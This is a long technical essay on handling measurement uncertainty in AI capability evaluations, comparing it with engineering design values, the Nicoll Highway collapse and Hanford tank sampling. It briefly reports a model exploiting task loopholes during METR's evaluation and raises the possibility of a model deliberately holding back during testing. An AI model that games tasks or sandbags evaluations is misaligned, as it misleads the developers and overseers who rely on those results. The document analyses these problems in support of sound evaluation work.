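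Whether exploits count as failures or successes changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the interval under the usual rule spans a factor of 8. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle which rule to use. The right rule depends on the claim, as it does with copied answers. For a claim about long software projects, stealing the answer isn't a success, but it doesn't prove that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly. For a claim about hacking, the exploits are evidence of ability.

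Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, which made the sampling uncertainty very large. The best next step would probably be to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks, because that would reduce both sampling and evaluation uncertainty. METR also thinks prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might recover some of the lost data.

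METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The scores are more useful than the trend, since a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it, but they came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging.

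### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which the company could no longer easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could do this, and its Risk Report that month rated the risk from automated research as "very low".

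METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and significant if it introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim.

| Problem with the survey | METR's rating | Would more respondents help? |
|---|---|---|
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Yes |
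| The lowest available answer was "<50% chance" | Significant | No |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | No |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | No |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor | No |

The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. People who put the chance at 0.1% and at 49% would have ticked the same box. Fifteen matching answers are consistent with up to 18% of similar staff disagreeing. Collecting 1,500 matching answers would cut that to 0.2%, but the chance those staff had in mind could still be anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage, which would take almost no extra effort.

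Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up with only these five could only lower the survey's estimate of the risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR originally rated Anthropic's claim about "none of the participants" as a significant problem, but it dropped this from an updated version of its review because it expected the company to correct the wording.

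Another problem was that the survey asked about full automation. METR thinks AI systems could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous by running all the experiments and doing all the engineering, even if people still chose the direction of research. Surveying more people about full automation can't rule that out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic couldn't have relied on public use in February, because a developer can't wait for months of it before deciding whether to release a model.

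### Where sampling error is larger

Sampling uncertainty tends to be larger than evaluation uncertainty when harms are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, the grader catches 70% of those, and experts remove the false alarms. The grader's misses lower the measured rate by 0.03 percentage points. With 300 prompts, the sampling error is 0.15 points, five times as much. It remains larger than the error from the grader's misses until the test has about 7,800 prompts.

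Very long tasks are expensive to write and run, so a test may contain only a few. With five tasks and a score of 30%, the random error is about 20 points, twice the 10-point shortfall from weak elicitation in the earlier example. METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours is an extreme case of this problem.

Trials with people are often too small as well. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 30% complete it with the model. If each group has 20 people, the measured difference has a standard error of 13.6 points, which is more than the true difference of 10. A flaw in the trial that adds a 5-point bias raises the total error to 14.5. Fixing the flaw would return the error to 13.6, while doubling both groups and leaving the flaw in place would cut it to 10.8.

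### Where to spend the next unit of effort

Eurachem's starting point is that the uncertainties from sampling and analysis should be roughly equal. If they are 10 and 3 units, the total is 10.4, and cutting the smaller one to 1 only lowers the total to 10.05. When the costs differ, the cheapest ratio is

sampling uncertainty/analytical uncertainty = (A/B)^(1/4),

where A and B are the costs of bringing sampling and analysis to the same level of uncertainty. If A is 16 times B, the chemist should accept twice as much uncertainty from sampling as from analysis.

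This formula assumes that halving either uncertainty takes four times the money. That holds for random error, but the effort needed to reduce bias is less predictable. An engineer might remove most of a shortfall in an afternoon by fixing the harness, or work on elicitation for a month and gain nothing. A more general rule is to spend the next unit of effort where the developer expects it to remove the most squared error. The table applies this rule to the earlier example, with 100 tasks and the variance held at 0.21.

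| Shortfall from weak elicitation | Total error | Squared error removed by doubling the tasks | Squared error removed by halving the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11.0 | 10.5 | 75 |
| 5 points | 6.8 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| 2.5 points | 5.2 | 10.5 | 4.7 |

If both improvements cost the same, the developer should halve the shortfall twice and then buy more tasks. If halving the shortfall costs five times as much as doubling the number of tasks, the developer should halve it once before adding tasks.

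To use the rule, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the bias. It can get one by changing one part of the test at a time on a subset of the tasks, such as by using the best available harness or having an expert regrade the answers. Because both versions use the same tasks, a few dozen are often enough to reveal a 10-point shortfall, though not to measure it precisely. If the score changes by more than the random error of the full test, the developer should improve the test before adding trials. If the score barely changes, adding trials is probably more useful, though an even stronger set-up might still have changed the score.

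The rule treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. But when the loss ratio is high, the developer should prioritize reducing errors that make the model look safer than it is. On a test of ability, that usually means improving elicitation before addressing contamination, even if the two biases are about the same size.

Sometimes neither improvement is worth making, because the decision would stay the same. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It still judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors, noting that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. A narrower range would probably not have changed that judgment.

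## How engineers set design values from few or conflicting measurements

After a developer has done all the testing it can afford, it must still choose a level of ability for its safeguards to withstand. Engineers call such a figure a design value and set it on the cautious side of what they measured. Structural engineers, aircraft makers and toxicologists all have rules for choosing one when measurements are expensive, and these rules usually require a larger margin when there is less evidence.

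### The cautious estimate of ground strength

Foundation engineers can test only a tiny part of the soil that will carry a building. In Europe they follow EN 1997, the part of the European structural design standards (the Eurocodes) that covers the ground. *Determination of representative values from derived values for verification with limit states* (Orr, Sorgatz and colleagues, 2025) explains how the second edition of EN 1997 matches the required caution to the evidence.

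| What the engineers have | What they design from |
|---|---|
| Enough test results from the site | A characteristic value, which they calculate statistically |
| Too few results for statistics | A "cautious estimate", based on the results, the site and experience of similar ground |
| Only typical values for that type of soil | A "very cautious estimate" |

The standard leaves the size of a cautious estimate to the engineer's judgement. As a check, Orr and colleagues recommend also calculating the statistical value. If the two values differ a lot, the engineer should find out why before choosing either.

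The right figure also depends on how the ground would fail. A large slope slides along a long surface, where strong and weak spots largely cancel out, so engineers estimate the average strength. A small foundation might rest entirely on one weak spot, so they use a strength that only 5% of the ground would fall below. With ten results and a variation of 30%, Orr and colleagues get 84% of the measured average for the slope and 48% for the foundation. Most real structures fall between these two cases.

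### How the margin shrinks as tests are added

*EN 1990* (2002), the Eurocode that sets the general basis of design, contains a formula for values based on tests:

X = mean × (1 − k × V).

X is the characteristic value, a strength that about 95% of the material should exceed. V is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The factor k depends on the number of tests.

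If engineers knew the true mean and variation, k would be 1.64, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below its average. With only a few tests, both figures could be wrong. The standard's factors allow for this and match

k = t × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of tests. The square root allows for error in the mean. The value t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for error in the variation. For three tests, t is 2.92 and k is 3.37.

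The table applies the formula to a material with a measured mean strength of 100 and a variation of 20%. The last two columns are for engineers who already know the variation from earlier work.

| Tests | k, variation estimated from these tests | Usable strength | k, variation already known | Usable strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 33 | 1.89 | 62 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 53 | 1.80 | 64 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 62 | 1.72 | 66 |
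| 30 | 1.73 | 65 | 1.67 | 67 |
| Very many | 1.64 | 67 | 1.64 | 67 |

Going from three tests to ten nearly doubles the usable strength, but further tests, however many, add at most about 6. The gap between 67 and 100 comes from real variation in the material, which testing can't remove.

If engineers know the variation in advance, three tests here give about the same usable strength as ten tests without that knowledge. Even a pessimistic guess can help. If the engineers assume a variation of 30% instead of estimating it from three tests, they can use a strength of 43 instead of 33. *EN 1990* says this approach is often preferable. It also says engineers should never assume a variation below 10% when they don't know it, because a few results can agree by luck.

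Engineers then usually divide the characteristic value by a partial factor to cover uncertainties that the tests didn't capture. For the peak cohesion of soil, the default factor in EN 1997 is 1.25, so a characteristic value of 62 becomes a design value of 49. Where national rules allow it, engineers can reduce the factor by 10% for structures whose failure would do the least harm, or raise it by 10% for those whose failure would do the most, which would lower the design value in this example to 45.

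*EN 1990* also has a table for calculating a design value directly, as a strength that only about 0.1% of the material would fall below. With ten tests and an unknown variation, k is 4.51 and the design value is 10. With eight tests, k is 5.07 and the formula gives an impossible strength below zero, because eight tests are too few to support an estimate of the 0.1% strength for a material this variable. Orr and colleagues had the same problem with a slope at Coca in Spain, where one calculation gave a cohesion of −11.3 kilopascals and they had to redo it with a cohesion of zero. In some cases, an engineer can avoid impossible values by designing for the worst credible value, meaning the most unfavourable one the property could realistically have. The engineer must then show that the structure is as reliable as the standard requires.

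The formula behind the k factors gives a 95% chance that the next specimen will be stronger than the characteristic value. Being 95% confident that 95% of all the material is stronger would require a k of about 2.91 for ten tests, which would reduce the usable strength from 62 to 42. Anyone who borrows the factors should be careful about this difference, because published descriptions of the confidence level vary. Orr and colleagues describe factors from the same formula as giving 95% confidence, but a note in *EN 1990* equates its method with a classical confidence of about 75%.

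### Tolerance limits for aircraft materials

The US rules for airliners, in eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, require manufacturers to choose a strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. This applies to any part whose failure alone would make a component lose its structural integrity. If other parts would safely take over the load, the required share is 90%, with the same confidence. A limit of this kind is called a tolerance limit.

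The simplest way to set a design value is to test enough specimens and use the strength of the weakest. Suppose 10% of the material is weaker than some value. The chance that 29 random specimens are all stronger than that value is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. The manufacturer can therefore be at least 95% confident that 90% of the material is stronger than the weakest of 29 specimens. With 28 specimens, the chance is 5.2%, just over the 5% limit. To make the same claim about 99% of the material, the manufacturer needs 299 specimens, which is also the number of trials without harm needed to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence.

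This method works for any distribution of strengths, but it typically sets the design value well below the true limit. If the material's strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, 90% of it is stronger than 74, but the weakest of 29 specimens will typically have a strength of about 59. Similarly, 99% of the material is stronger than 53, but the weakest of 299 specimens will typically have a strength of about 43.

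A manufacturer that assumes strengths follow a bell curve can make either claim with ten specimens, using k factors of about 2.36 and 3.98, which give design strengths of 53 and 20. But ten specimens can't show whether the weakest 1% of the material follows the curve, so the manufacturer has replaced 289 tests with an assumption. That assumption is safer for an alloy with a long production history than for a new one.

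Both methods also require the specimens to represent the material that will go into aircraft. The rule therefore counts only tests of material that meets an approved specification, and it requires the manufacturer to account for heat and moisture where they matter. The manufacturer may use a higher design value if it tests a specimen from each item before using that item.

### Uncertainty factors and missing studies

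Toxicologists often have to set a safe dose for people from experiments on animals. They usually start with the highest dose at which the animals showed no harm, then divide it by an uncertainty factor for each way the experiment falls short. According to FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, EPA's factors cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, studies shorter than a lifetime, studies in which even the lowest dose did harm, and gaps in the available research. Each factor is typically 10 or 3 unless good data on the chemical support another value. Together they divide the dose by 10 to 3,000.

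The factor for gaps in the research gives a chemical's manufacturer a reason to pay for missing studies. Suppose rats show no harm at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 10 for the difference between rats and people, and by another 10 for especially sensitive people, gives a limit of 0.3 milligrams. If nobody has studied whether the chemical harms a developing foetus, a further factor of 3 lowers the limit to 0.1 milligrams. A reassuring study would remove that factor and triple the permitted dose.

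Toxicologists can check whether a factor of 3 or 10 is large enough by looking at chemicals that have a full set of studies. For each chemical, they compare the highest harmless dose in one type of study with that in another. If the second dose is often a fifth of the first, a factor of 3 is too small to make up for a missing second study. A meeting report from TERA, a toxicology non-profit, describes a review that calculated such ratios for five types of study, using data from two US government databases.

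Multiplying several cautious factors can produce more caution than anyone intended. Suppose an estimate of a safe dose needs three independent corrections, each as likely to raise the dose as to lower it, and each with a 95% chance of being smaller than a factor of 10. If the corrections follow a lognormal distribution, dividing the dose by 10 for each correction, or 1,000 in total, would be enough in about 99.8% of cases. Dividing by 54 would be enough in 95% of cases, because the three corrections are unlikely to all be large at once. A developer that adds separate margins for weak prompting, missing tools and untested tasks would overshoot in the same way, unless the errors have a common cause.

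### When measurements conflict

These methods assume that the measurements broadly agree. Suppose instead that one laboratory reports 10 ± 1 and another reports 16 ± 1. Two such results should typically differ by about 1.4, but these differ by 6.

Engineers first look for blunders, such as faulty instruments, mislabelled samples and copying errors. Orr and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that any result more than two standard deviations from the mean can count as an outlier. But about 5% of sound results would be that far out by chance, so engineers should use the rule to decide which results to investigate. A low reading may come from a bad test or from a weak layer that could bring down the building, so it would be dangerous to delete it without finding out which.

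Next, engineers ask whether both laboratories measured the same quantity. Clay at the bottom of an excavation swells and weakens after workers remove the soil above it, so a test before digging gives a higher strength than a test afterwards. Both results can be right, but only the second applies to the ground that will carry the building. Similarly, Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores average 81%, which doesn't match the model's performance with either harness.

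If the conflict survives both checks, at least one laboratory has probably overlooked a source of error. Physicists often handle this with the Birge ratio, which compares the actual scatter of the results with the scatter that their error bars predict:

R = √[sum of ((result − weighted mean)/uncertainty)² / (number of results − 1)].

The weighted mean gives more weight to results with smaller error bars. Here the error bars are equal, so the mean is 13 and each result is 3 away from it. R is √(9 + 9), or 4.24. The standard error of the mean would normally be 1/√2, or 0.71. Multiplying by R raises it to 3.0, so the combined result is 13 ± 3.

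Even that is too confident, because two results are very little evidence of how much laboratories differ in general. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) gives a Bayesian version of the ratio that multiplies R by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)), where n is the number of results. The correction is 1.13 for ten results and 1.73 for four. It needs at least four results, because the formula divides by zero for three and has no real value for two.

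The Birge ratio also stretches every error bar by the same factor, which makes it a poor choice when laboratories have very different hidden errors. If the second laboratory had reported 16 ± 0.2, the Birge method would give 15.8 ± 1.2, with almost no weight on the first laboratory's result. An alternative is to assume that every laboratory has an unknown bias of similar size and add the same extra variance to each result, which gives 13.1 ± 3.0. This is usually safer for AI evaluations, where a written exam with thousands of questions can have a tiny error bar and a large bias. Under the Birge method, such an exam would far outweigh a small laboratory trial that came much closer to the real danger.

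Some disagreement between measurements is expected and doesn't call for wider error bars. In a comparison published by BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, seven institutes assigned values to a one-kilogram standard. The German and Canadian results differed by 0.037 milligrams, about 2.1 times their combined uncertainty, and on their own they might have looked like a conflict. But seven institutes make 21 pairs, so one difference of that size is unremarkable. The Birge ratio, which compares the scatter of the results with the scatter their error bars predict, is about 0.9 across all seven, assuming independent errors, so the original error bars were wide enough. Measurements of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in physics, did conflict, and Toman's *Alternative Analyses of Measurements of the Planck Constant* uses them to compare the Birge method with others.

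Engineers sometimes weight conflicting results by the quality of the test, but this can also go wrong. Orr and colleagues combined four ways of measuring soil strength in Sweden's Göta älv valley. At a depth of 3 metres, three of the methods gave characteristic strengths between 21 and 26 kilopascals. The method they trusted most gave 5.7 kilopascals, probably largely because it had only four samples, which made the statistical margin very wide. They gave this method 65% of the weight and got a combined strength of 11.7 kilopascals, which they called "presumably very conservative". Another way of combining the data gave about twice that. An engineer could avoid this problem by combining the best estimates first and then applying a single margin for the number of samples.

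If nobody can explain the conflict, the engineer designs for the worse case, which for a material's strength means starting from the lower measurement, 10. If one laboratory is wrong, the true strength is near 10 or near 16, and a structure that relies on 13 will be unsafe if the true strength is 10. Allowing for the first laboratory's own error bar, the engineer might use 10 − 1.64 × 1, or 8.4. The widened average from the Birge method gives almost the same figure, 13 − 1.64 × 3, or 8.1. But if the second laboratory reports 16 ± 0.2, the Birge method gives 13.9, while the worse case is still 8.4. Designing for the worse case costs more, and the extra cost is a guide to how much it would be worth paying to resolve the conflict.

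### What carries over to AI

A safeguard has to withstand a model's ability, as a wall has to withstand the wind, so a cautious design value is above the mean. The formula becomes mean × (1 + k × V). Changing the sign isn't enough, because weak elicitation only ever makes an AI model look less capable, whereas pulling a steel bar until it breaks measures that bar's strength with errors in either direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst harmful behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

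The k factor accounts for scatter between results but not for a shortfall they all share. Suppose ten expert teams using a model succeed on an average of 30% of hacking tasks, with a coefficient of variation of 20% between teams. The formula gives a design value of 42%. If attackers with better tools could reach 50%, safeguards designed for 42% would be too weak. Testing a hundred more teams with the same tools and similar results would lower k and reduce the design value to about 40%, even further below what attackers could reach. The developer needs a separate margin for weak elicitation, which no standard provides.

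AI developers also lack an agreed population of tasks. *EN 1990* allows its statistical methods only for data from identified, sufficiently homogeneous populations, and the aircraft rule relies on approved specifications. If a model fails all 29 tasks drawn at random from a collection of hacking tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail at least 90% of the collection. But nobody has a list of all the ways to attack a hospital, and an attacker would choose the tasks the model does best.

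The distinction between average and local strength helps a little. Whether a model could speed up AI research across a whole company depends mainly on its average ability over many tasks, much as a slope depends on the average strength of the soil. Whether it could help someone break into a network may depend on one exceptional skill, which an overall average could hide. In that case, the developer should treat each important skill as a separate population. EN 1997 calls for treating weak layers in the ground separately for the same reason.

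AI developers also have no record of failures to set their margins from, whereas builders have centuries of experience with structures that stood or fell, and toxicologists can compare thousands of studies. The nearest AI equivalent of a partial factor is a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds, one measured in months and the other in effective compute, which is the computing power used to build a model, adjusted for better algorithms. The developer chooses tests that a model should pass only when it is within the buffer's distance of a capability threshold. But the developer has to guess how large the buffer should be, which is why Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer.

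Using formulas from bridge building to design AI safeguards could make guesses look like science. That risk is a good reason not to claim 95% confidence for a margin based on judgement, but a weaker reason to leave out the margin. Even in structural engineering, margins don't come straight from failure statistics, and *EN 1990* cautions that its target level of reliability doesn't necessarily indicate how often structures actually fail. Engineers can make a cautious estimate, use a worst credible value or design for the worse of two conflicting results without knowing any failure rate.

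The methods would also shift the burden of missing evidence onto the developer. A developer that runs few tests will usually find fewer dangerous abilities, and if it treats that as reassurance, it can release its model with weaker safeguards. Under the Eurocode formula, an engineer who runs three tests instead of ten must design with about half the usable strength. A developer could apply the same principle by committing in advance to stricter safeguards for each important test it leaves out, such as a laboratory trial with novices. It could relax them if it later ran the trial and the result was reassuring.

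Developers can start building the missing record too. For each past model, they could divide the best result anyone obtained within six months of release by the result from their own tests before release. In an invented example, the average ratio for time horizons is 1.4, with a variation of 20% between models. For a new model measured at 2 hours, the formula then gives a design value of 4.7 hours if the record covers three models, 3.9 hours if it covers ten, and 3.7 hours if it covers very many. The calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. That assumption would fail for a model that deliberately held back during testing, so a developer that suspected this would have to design for the worst credible value instead.

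## When engineers begin building before measurement is complete

Designing for the worst credible ground is safe but often wasteful, because the ground usually turns out to be better. An engineer who can keep measuring during construction can instead design for the most likely ground, watch how it behaves, and strengthen the structure if it behaves worse than expected. The American soil engineer Ralph Peck gave this approach, called the observational method, its standard form in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *What is the observational method?*, Peck argued that engineers put a lot of effort into site investigations that still gave an incomplete picture of the ground.

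### Peck's method, step by step

Suppose engineers want to dig a deep trench with a wall on each side. They explore the ground only until they know which layers it contains and roughly how strong each one is. From this they work out the most probable conditions and the worst conditions consistent with the evidence. They design the walls and their supports for the most probable conditions.

They then choose something to observe, such as how far the walls move inwards, and calculate its expected value in both cases. Before anyone digs, they also decide what they will do at each possible reading. In the invented example below, the walls are expected to move 25 millimetres by a certain depth in the most probable ground and 60 millimetres in the worst credible ground.

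| Movement | What it suggests | Action chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 mm | The ground is about as expected | Keep digging |
| 30 to 40 mm | The ground is weaker than expected | Bring extra struts to the site |
| 40 to 60 mm | The ground is close to the worst credible case | Stop digging and install the extra struts |
| Over 60 mm | The ground is worse than anyone allowed for | Clear the site, refill part of the trench and redesign |

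Only then do they build, take the measurements and change the design where the readings call for it.

Peck thought nobody should use the method without a plan for every unfavourable situation that the observations might reveal. Engineers must also be able to alter the design during construction. The observations have to be reliable, show what matters, and reach people in a form that prompts them to act quickly. Sometimes no such observations are available. Powderham and O'Brien give the example of Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow Airport, where designers found that they couldn't reliably obtain the critical observations.

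The action levels depend on how long a response takes. Suppose the wall would fail after moving 80 millimetres, and it moves 3 millimetres a day in bad ground. If the extra struts take six days to install, the wall moves another 18 millimetres, so the engineers have to start installing them by 62 millimetres. If they read the instruments only once a week, the wall could move 21 millimetres before they notice, so they have to act on any reading above 41 millimetres. The table therefore sets the limit for digging at about half the movement that would cause a collapse.

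This calculation assumes that the wall moves steadily. Peck warned that the method is much less certain when failure is progressive, meaning that one part gives way and passes its load to its neighbours, which then give way too. The structure can then collapse before anyone can fit a strut, even after tolerable readings.

### The Nicoll Highway collapse

In 2004, builders in Singapore were digging a trench for an underground railway next to the Nicoll Highway. It was the country's deepest excavation in marine clay, and they had reached 30 of a planned 33 metres. Two concrete walls held back the soil, and nine levels of steel struts braced them apart. The struts pressed against horizontal beams, called walers, that spread the load along the walls. On 20 April the walls caved in, part of the highway fell into the trench, and four people died.

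The Government of Singapore's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) traced the collapse to two design errors. The designers used a soil model that overestimated the clay's strength, and they made the connections between struts and walers too weak. The weak connections, together with departures from the design during construction, left the bracing about 50% weaker than it should have been.

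The builders had instruments that could have revealed both problems. They tracked the bending of the walls with inclinometers and measured the force in the struts every hour. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) reports that when the walls moved past the alarm level, the builders reran their computer model with weaker soil until it reproduced the largest movement they had measured, a method called back analysis. They did this twice, each time relaxing the alarm level and carrying on.

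Back analysis is a legitimate way to learn from measurements if the new model fits all of them. This back analysis matched the largest movement but not the curve of the wall. It also predicted more force in the struts than the gauges showed. The inquiry called this kind of back analysis "a curve fitting exercise" for justifying further work. All the experts agreed that work in that area should have stopped after the second back analysis.

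The alarm for the struts was no better, because it could only warn of too much force. Its lowest threshold was 50% of the design load, and the readings never exceeded 35%. Those low readings were also a warning sign, since a strut carrying little force isn't holding up the wall. When workers saw walers buckling on the morning of the collapse, the site engineer checked the forces, found them below the alarm level and was reassured. The Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004) says the strut readings later proved to be wrong. According to the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling, the experts accepted the trend in the readings but not the size of the forces. Even the trend should have prompted questions, because the walls were moving closer together while the force between them stayed level or fell.

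Iwasaki (2011), in *A Case Study of Observational Method for a Failed Geotechnical Excavation*, works out when the engineers should have acted. The builders had injected a slab of cement-like grout into the soil to prop the walls apart below the struts. Laboratory tests suggested that such a slab would fail if squeezed by about 2% of its width. With a safety factor of 2, the limit was 1%, or 20 centimetres across the trench. The walls had moved that far at the slab's depth after the sixth level of struts, when the builders still had time to treat more soil or add struts. By the eighth level, the walls had moved 35 centimetres, or 1.8%. Iwasaki calculated the limit in hindsight, but the builders could have calculated it before they dug.

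About three months before the collapse, a university professor pointed out the mistake in the soil model. Senior technical staff at the Land Transport Authority, which had commissioned the railway, agreed that it was serious, but senior managers took no action. An engineer quoted by Tunnels and Tunnelling said that readings from about 70% of the 31 inclinometers along the excavation had exceeded the predicted values. When that many readings are too high, the most likely explanation is that the predictions were wrong everywhere, and adjusting them one place at a time hides this. The builders were also trying to do two months' work in one to meet a handover date. Nobody issued a stop-work order, which the inquiry considered a critical failure.

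The builders had changed the design during construction, as the observational method requires, but the change made matters worse. After walers buckled at a nearby section in February, the builders replaced the stiffening plates in the connections with pieces of steel channel. The new connection was about as strong as the old one, but it lost most of its strength suddenly once it began to give way. The inquiry thought that with plates throughout, the failure would probably have been slower and confined to a small area. A change made in response to a warning therefore needs the same checks as the original design.

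David Hight, who gave expert evidence for the contractor, disputed that the design errors made the collapse inevitable. He argued that the forces in the lowest struts had hardly changed since the connection first yielded, and that the collapse was probably set off by vertical movement between the walls and the posts supporting the struts. The inquiry still blamed the design. But if Hight was right, even a well-designed alarm on the strut forces might have given little warning that day, and engineers would have needed to rely on the earlier wall movements and the buckling to justify stopping work.

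### Hanford's unexplored tanks

The engineers at Nicoll Highway had plenty of measurements and misused them, but those at Hanford had too few. Hanford is a site in Washington state where the US made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The work left radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and the Department of Energy (DOE) intends to turn much of it into glass.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. Its *Recommendation 93-5 to the Secretary of Energy* (1993) reported that crews had sampled only 22 of the waste tanks, including 4 of the 54 that raised the greatest safety concerns. One tank periodically released a flammable mixture of gases. The Board warned that the Department of Energy couldn't realistically decide how to retrieve, transport or treat the waste until it knew what the waste was.

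The waste differed markedly from tank to tank, and crews took too few samples from each tank to characterise all of its contents. The waste also lies in layers, and *Hanford Cleanup* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares the sludge at the bottom to peanut butter. A single core can therefore miss a lot even within one tank.

Yet the laboratories ran an exhaustive set of measurements on every sample. The Board identified this and the difficulty of getting into the tanks as the two main causes of delay. As in the survey of lead in soil, more exact analysis would have done little to reduce the larger source of doubt. If the 22 tanks had been a random selection and none had contained some dangerous substance, as many as 21 of the 177 could still have contained it, at 95% confidence, however precisely the laboratories had analysed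 the samples. A DOE audit in 1993 also found significant weaknesses in both the sampling and the laboratory work.

The Board wanted DOE to do the smallest set of analyses that would meet the safety requirements, finishing the most worrying tanks in two years and the rest a year later. It also wanted DOE to schedule the sampling around the engineering work, so that designers would get the information they needed.

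DOE's first response resembled Peck's idea of finding the worst credible case. DOE's *Recommendation 93-5 Implementation Plan* (1994) called for extra samples from "bounding tanks", which historical records suggested might hold the most extreme concentrations of substances that mattered for disposal. This is much cheaper than sampling every tank equally, but it depends on the records being right. The work remained too slow, and a revised plan in 1996 gave priority to 28 tanks, according to the *High priority tank sampling and analysis report*. The revised *Implementation Plan* also committed DOE to sampling all 177 tanks unless it could justify another method. In October 1999, DOE told the Board that it had met its commitments and proposed closing the recommendation (DOE 1999). It said it would continue to characterise the waste, partly to plan its disposal.

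DOE began building the plant for the most radioactive waste in 2000 and was still learning about the waste as it built. In 2012 it stopped work on the Pretreatment Facility, the building meant to separate the waste into more and less radioactive streams, because engineers hadn't shown that the mixing vessels could keep the solids moving. Settled solids could trap flammable hydrogen or, in the worst case, collect enough plutonium to start a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the solids settle depends on the size and density of the particles and the thickness of the sludge, which vary between tanks. Better samples would have solved only part of the problem, because the engineers also had to show that the mixers worked at full size.

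DOE then looked for ways to treat waste without the unfinished building. For the mostly liquid, less radioactive waste, it adopted a simpler treatment that removes 99% of the caesium and strontium before the rest goes to a glass plant. That plant began treating waste in October 2025, and by May 2026 it had turned more than 100,000 gallons into glass, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Grouting Hanford tank waste could cost more than $1.1B* (2026). DOE began burying the glass on site in 2026.

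Treatment of the most radioactive waste is further behind. In a 2024 report, GAO put the cost of completing the facilities for it at about $20 billion. DOE and its regulators agreed that year to feed this waste directly to the glass plant as well. *GAO: DOE Should Explore Alternative Methods to Treat Hanford Waste* (Energy Communities Alliance, 2024) reports that the agreement left open how DOE would reconfigure the plant. GAO reports that, as of April 2026, DOE was also considering proposals to set some of the less radioactive waste in grout instead of glass.

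Some of this expense has causes other than ignorance of what was in the tanks. In another report, GAO estimates that using grout for the remaining less radioactive waste could save up to $210 billion. That saving depends mainly on the choice of treatment and on the law. DOE manages all the tank waste as high-level waste as a matter of policy, and GAO has asked Congress to clarify when DOE may do otherwise, a legal question that even a perfect inventory of the tanks in 2000 wouldn't have settled.

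### The case against waiting at Hanford

Waiting for a complete inventory would also have caused problems. Crews had to take core samples from tanks that could contain flammable gas, and DOE's revised plan included qualifying its rotary drilling equipment for such conditions. Each sample needed scarce laboratory time. Meanwhile, the waste would have stayed in ageing tanks, and even a thorough survey would have left doubt about the parts of each tank the cores missed.

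These are good reasons not to sample everything, but they don't justify building every part of the plant early. DOE could treat the liquid without knowing how every kind of sludge would behave in a mixing vessel, because the liquid didn't have to pass through the Pretreatment Facility. Building that facility early was much riskier, since its design depended on the properties DOE understood least. Once radioactive waste has passed through such a building, workers can't safely enter parts of it to replace a vessel whose design turns out to be wrong.

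It is therefore useful to compare the cost of a measurement with the cost of the part that depends on it. Suppose a vessel costs 100 to build, and there is a 30% chance that the sludge will prove too thick for it and the builders will have to replace it. The expected waste from building now is 30. If sampling costs 5 and a year's delay costs 10, it is better to sample first. If the builders could adapt the vessel later for 20, the expected waste would be only 6 and they should build now, even though the chance of being wrong is the same. These figures are invented and assume that the samples would settle the question.

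### When it is defensible to start early

Peck's rules and the two cases suggest five conditions for starting before measurement is complete.

Builders need to know enough to put limits on the worst credible case. Bounding tanks are one way to look for those limits. Past experience is another, but less useful when a project goes beyond it. Builders in Singapore had braced trenches successfully for decades, but only to depths of about 20 metres in this kind of ground. The inquiry's interim report recommended a larger safety factor for designs with novel features or special uncertainties.

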